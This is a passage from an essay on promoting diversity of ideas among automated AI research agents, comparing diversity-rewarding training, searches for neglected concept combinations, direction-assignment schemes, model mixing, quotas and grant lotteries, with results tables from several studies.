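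AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. These results came from whole systems with strong models and very fast scoring, so they are weak evidence that the islands themselves helped.

Wen and colleagues rejected this kind of search because it can drop a sound idea because of one bad setting. The agent in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* avoids this by reading its experiment logs. It returns to a promising idea that failed because of poor execution, and it starts a new line of work if its records show that it hasn't tried some kind of approach. The paper attributes the agent's results more to this combination than to variety alone.

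Somebody still has to choose the features that define the grid, and a method that differs in some other way has no cell of its own. The grid could cover problems as well as methods, with a column for each alignment failure. Since the algorithm compares solutions only within a cell, the failures would not need a common scale. But each failure would need some way to score solutions, so the grid would leave out problems without benchmarks, which are the ones automation is most likely to neglect.

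### Rewarding variety in training

Developers could also train a model to give varied answers without special requests. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request and becomes more likely to give the ones that scored well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the score. A classifier decides which answers mean the same thing, and the diversity of an answer is the share of the other answers that differ from it. The reward is

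reward = quality × diversity.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The other two differ from all the rest and earn the full 0.9. A joke with a quality of zero would earn nothing, however unusual it was.

The table compares this with training on quality alone. "Distinct answers" is the average number of answers with different meanings on a test of variety. The win rate comes from a separate test of quality, judged by GPT-4o.

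| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | None added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality alone | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | Quality × diversity | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Variety did not reduce quality here. Li and colleagues think rewarding it made the models explore more during training and so find better answers.

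Results on research ideas are less encouraging. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer each request six times, once in each of six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers. The paper compares this method with the multiplied reward on two tasks: proposing a hypothesis to explain a dataset, and proposing the title and abstract of a new paper from a list of earlier work. It measures variety as the average distance between the model's answers.

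| | Hypotheses: variety | Hypotheses: quality | New papers: variety | New papers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.144 | 4.03 | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.222 | 3.44 | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| Six roles with a threshold | 0.547 | 3.80 | 0.176 | 3.96 |

The six roles made hypotheses far more varied with a small loss of quality, but they hardly affected proposals for new papers. The multiplied reward made those proposals more varied but almost halved their quality. With Li and colleagues' training data, the reward changed both variety and quality much less. Neither method made the proposals much more varied without a large loss of quality, and proposing a new paper is closer to deciding what to work on than proposing a hypothesis is.

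Both methods also rely on a second model, trained on preferences about ordinary answers, to judge quality. If that model underrates an unfamiliar research idea, the idea earns little or no credit for being different. A laboratory could judge ideas by experimental results instead, but Si, Yang and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they combined such results with a penalty for similar ideas.

### Looking where researchers would not

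Another approach is to search among ideas that people are unlikely to have. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans did this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They built a network that links scientists to the materials and properties they have written about, and used random walks through it to estimate how easily a scientist could connect a given material with a given property. Including the scientists improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% compared with using the content of papers alone. Sourati and Evans then looked for pairs that seemed scientifically plausible but that no scientist was well placed to connect.

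For some properties, such as how well a material turns heat into electricity, researchers could compare these "alien" hypotheses with calculations from physics. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for checking whether an untried method would work.

Artiles and colleagues adapted the approach to research on language models. Researchers in this field publish so widely that a short walk connects nearly every pair of concepts, so they trained two small models instead. One estimates how well a set of three concepts fits together, based on which concepts appear in the same papers. The other estimates how close the set is to the past work of existing researchers. The ranking score is

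(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

where both parts are on a common scale and β sets how far the search moves away from what researchers would think of.

To test the scores, they built everything from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million combinations, and counted how many of the top 10,000 appeared in 2025 papers. The last column counts combinations whose three concepts had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

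| β | 2025 combinations found | Of these, entirely new |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Giving some weight to unavailability helped the search find new combinations, but with too much weight it found none that people later worked on. The zero in the last row could mean that those ideas were poor or that researchers hadn't reached them yet. Any test against later papers has this problem, because it counts only the ideas people had.

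With β at 0.7, the method produced 300 combinations with a Vendi score of 225, compared with 198 for Claude when it made all its choices in one conversation. Human raters gave ten of these combinations an average of 4.03 for overall quality, the same as ten of Claude's own ideas. But ten random combinations scored 3.75, slightly above Gemini's 3.68. Claude wrote up all the combinations as proposals, so the ratings may partly reflect how well it can make an arbitrary combination sound sensible. When agents developed the ideas into research reports, none of the method's ten drifted into interpretability, whereas most of Claude's had.

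This kind of search can suggest new problems as well as new methods, but only from concepts already in the literature. It also can't show why a combination is missing. Artiles and colleagues warn that researchers may have avoided some combinations for ethical or safety reasons, and a search for neglected ideas could turn these up.

### Spreading suggestions across a community

Xu and colleagues, whose pilot gave 24 researchers one direction each, also designed a way to keep such suggestions apart. A model reads each researcher's publications and writes a profile, then proposes five directions for that person. It scores each direction by whether the researcher could carry it out, could understand the relevant literature, and would learn something from it. The program then picks one direction per person, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

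fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already picked.

A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to somebody else's direction scores 0.62. Another with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.66, so the program ranks it higher.

For 95 researchers, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, while average fit hardly changed (0.774 and 0.773). Most people had a second direction that suited them about as well as the first, so the overlap was largely avoidable. Sixteen researchers more often preferred sets of these directions to sets from a simpler prompt for breadth, distinctness and quality. But nobody pursued the directions, and Claude Haiku both wrote them and scored their fit.

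Copies of one model all have the same background, so their fit scores for a given direction would not differ. A laboratory could still use the penalty for similarity when it assigns directions. It could also give agents different papers to read or different past projects to remember, which would imitate the specialisation that leads human scientists to pursue different ideas.

### Mixing models and keeping teams apart

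Using models from several developers is an obvious way to get different backgrounds. Earlier tests suggest it helps, but less than one might hope, because models from different companies share many preferences. In the small test by Chen, Tong and colleagues, mixing models raised the variety of expert groups' proposals by 34%. Groups with a leader gained 15%, which could be chance. That test compared mixed groups on five topics with single-model groups on 20, so some of the difference may come from the topics. Their larger test used the same 20 topics for both, and mixed junior groups produced more varied proposals on 19 of them. These figures don't measure the quality of the proposals.

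Mixing models has practical drawbacks too. The best model for a task may be much better than the second best, and a company may not want to send unpublished research to a competitor's model. It could run open-weight models on its own computers, but these are usually some months behind the best models.

A laboratory could also delay the exchange of results, so that a team doesn't settle on one method because of an early success. Zollman's simulations support this for hard problems, and FunSearch's islands already work this way. The evidence from language models is mixed. Chen, Tong and colleagues had agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's. Discussions then began with more variety, but the final proposals from separate senior groups were more alike. One possible reason is that an agent working alone falls back on the idea the model produces most readily, which is the same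 in every group. When agents were divided into subgroups, critical exchanges lasted longer in tests with DeepSeek-V3, but variety seemed to fall with the reasoning model o1-mini.

Delayed sharing would therefore work best with different models or different starting directions. But agents may repeat one another's failures, and the one August team that worked this way did worse than the original. A compromise would be to share failures immediately and hold back only the scores of successful methods for a day or two.

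### Quotas and lotteries

A laboratory could reserve a share of its computing power for methods that few agents choose, to stop different starting ideas from disappearing as they did in the August jailbreak teams. Kitcher's model gives a reason for such a quota, but the AAR trials did not test one.

A short calculation shows how large the share might need to be. Suppose a neglected family of methods has a 50% chance of being good. If it is good, each attempt at it has an independent 10% chance of beating the current best method, and if it is bad, no attempt will succeed.

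| Attempts | Chance that a good family shows its worth | Chance that the family is good if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

A team learns little about a family of methods from four failed attempts, but after 20 it can drop the family with some confidence. Giving five neglected families 20 attempts each would take 100 half-hour training runs, equal to about 6% of the 1,601 methods in the August trial. Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, since the copies may all make the same mistake, so the agents would need more attempts or a different model for some of them. Attempts that fail because of a bug should not count.

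This works only if the good version of a method can succeed in a short experiment. For methods that need a large training run, 20 attempts might cost more than a laboratory can afford, so it would have to pick a few by judgement.

Some funding bodies use partial lotteries when they can't reliably rank good proposals. Reviewers reject the applications that fall below a standard, and a random draw decides among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this system since 2013 for grants meant to support unconventional research, and the British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022. Supporters argue that panels are better at spotting weak applications than at choosing among strong ones, and that a draw removes the panels' bias towards familiar work from the final choice.

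The case for a lottery may be stronger for AI safety proposals, since the experts who scored them for TASTE hardly agreed at first on which were better. But a lottery doesn't correct a lack of variety in the pool. If 70 of 100 machine-written proposals are about self-training, an average of seven out of ten places will go to self-training. To widen the search, the laboratory would have to draw a method family or a research problem first and then a proposal within it. Reviewers can also still reject unfamiliar ideas as unsound in the first stage, before the lottery.

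### People setting the agenda

A laboratory could have people choose the problems and agents do only the work within each one, as in both AAR trials. Choosing problems need not take much of people's time, and people can include problems that no benchmark covers, provided that they don't choose only what agents do well.

People probably add more by choosing different problems than by suggesting methods for a problem that already has a score, since human ideas did not improve the August teams' results. They can also notice when a whole kind of work is missing. An annual survey such as Arb Research's could serve as a rough checklist of research agendas, each of which should get at least some of the agents' time.

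How people choose what the agents study also matters. An agenda that only one of ten researchers believes in will get nothing if they put the choice to a vote, but up to a tenth of the work if each researcher directs a tenth of the agents. Dividing the agents this way protects bad ideas as well as good ones, and for problems without a score, even many failed runs won't settle which is which. The researcher would have to persuade colleagues with arguments and partial results, as people do now, and that might take years.
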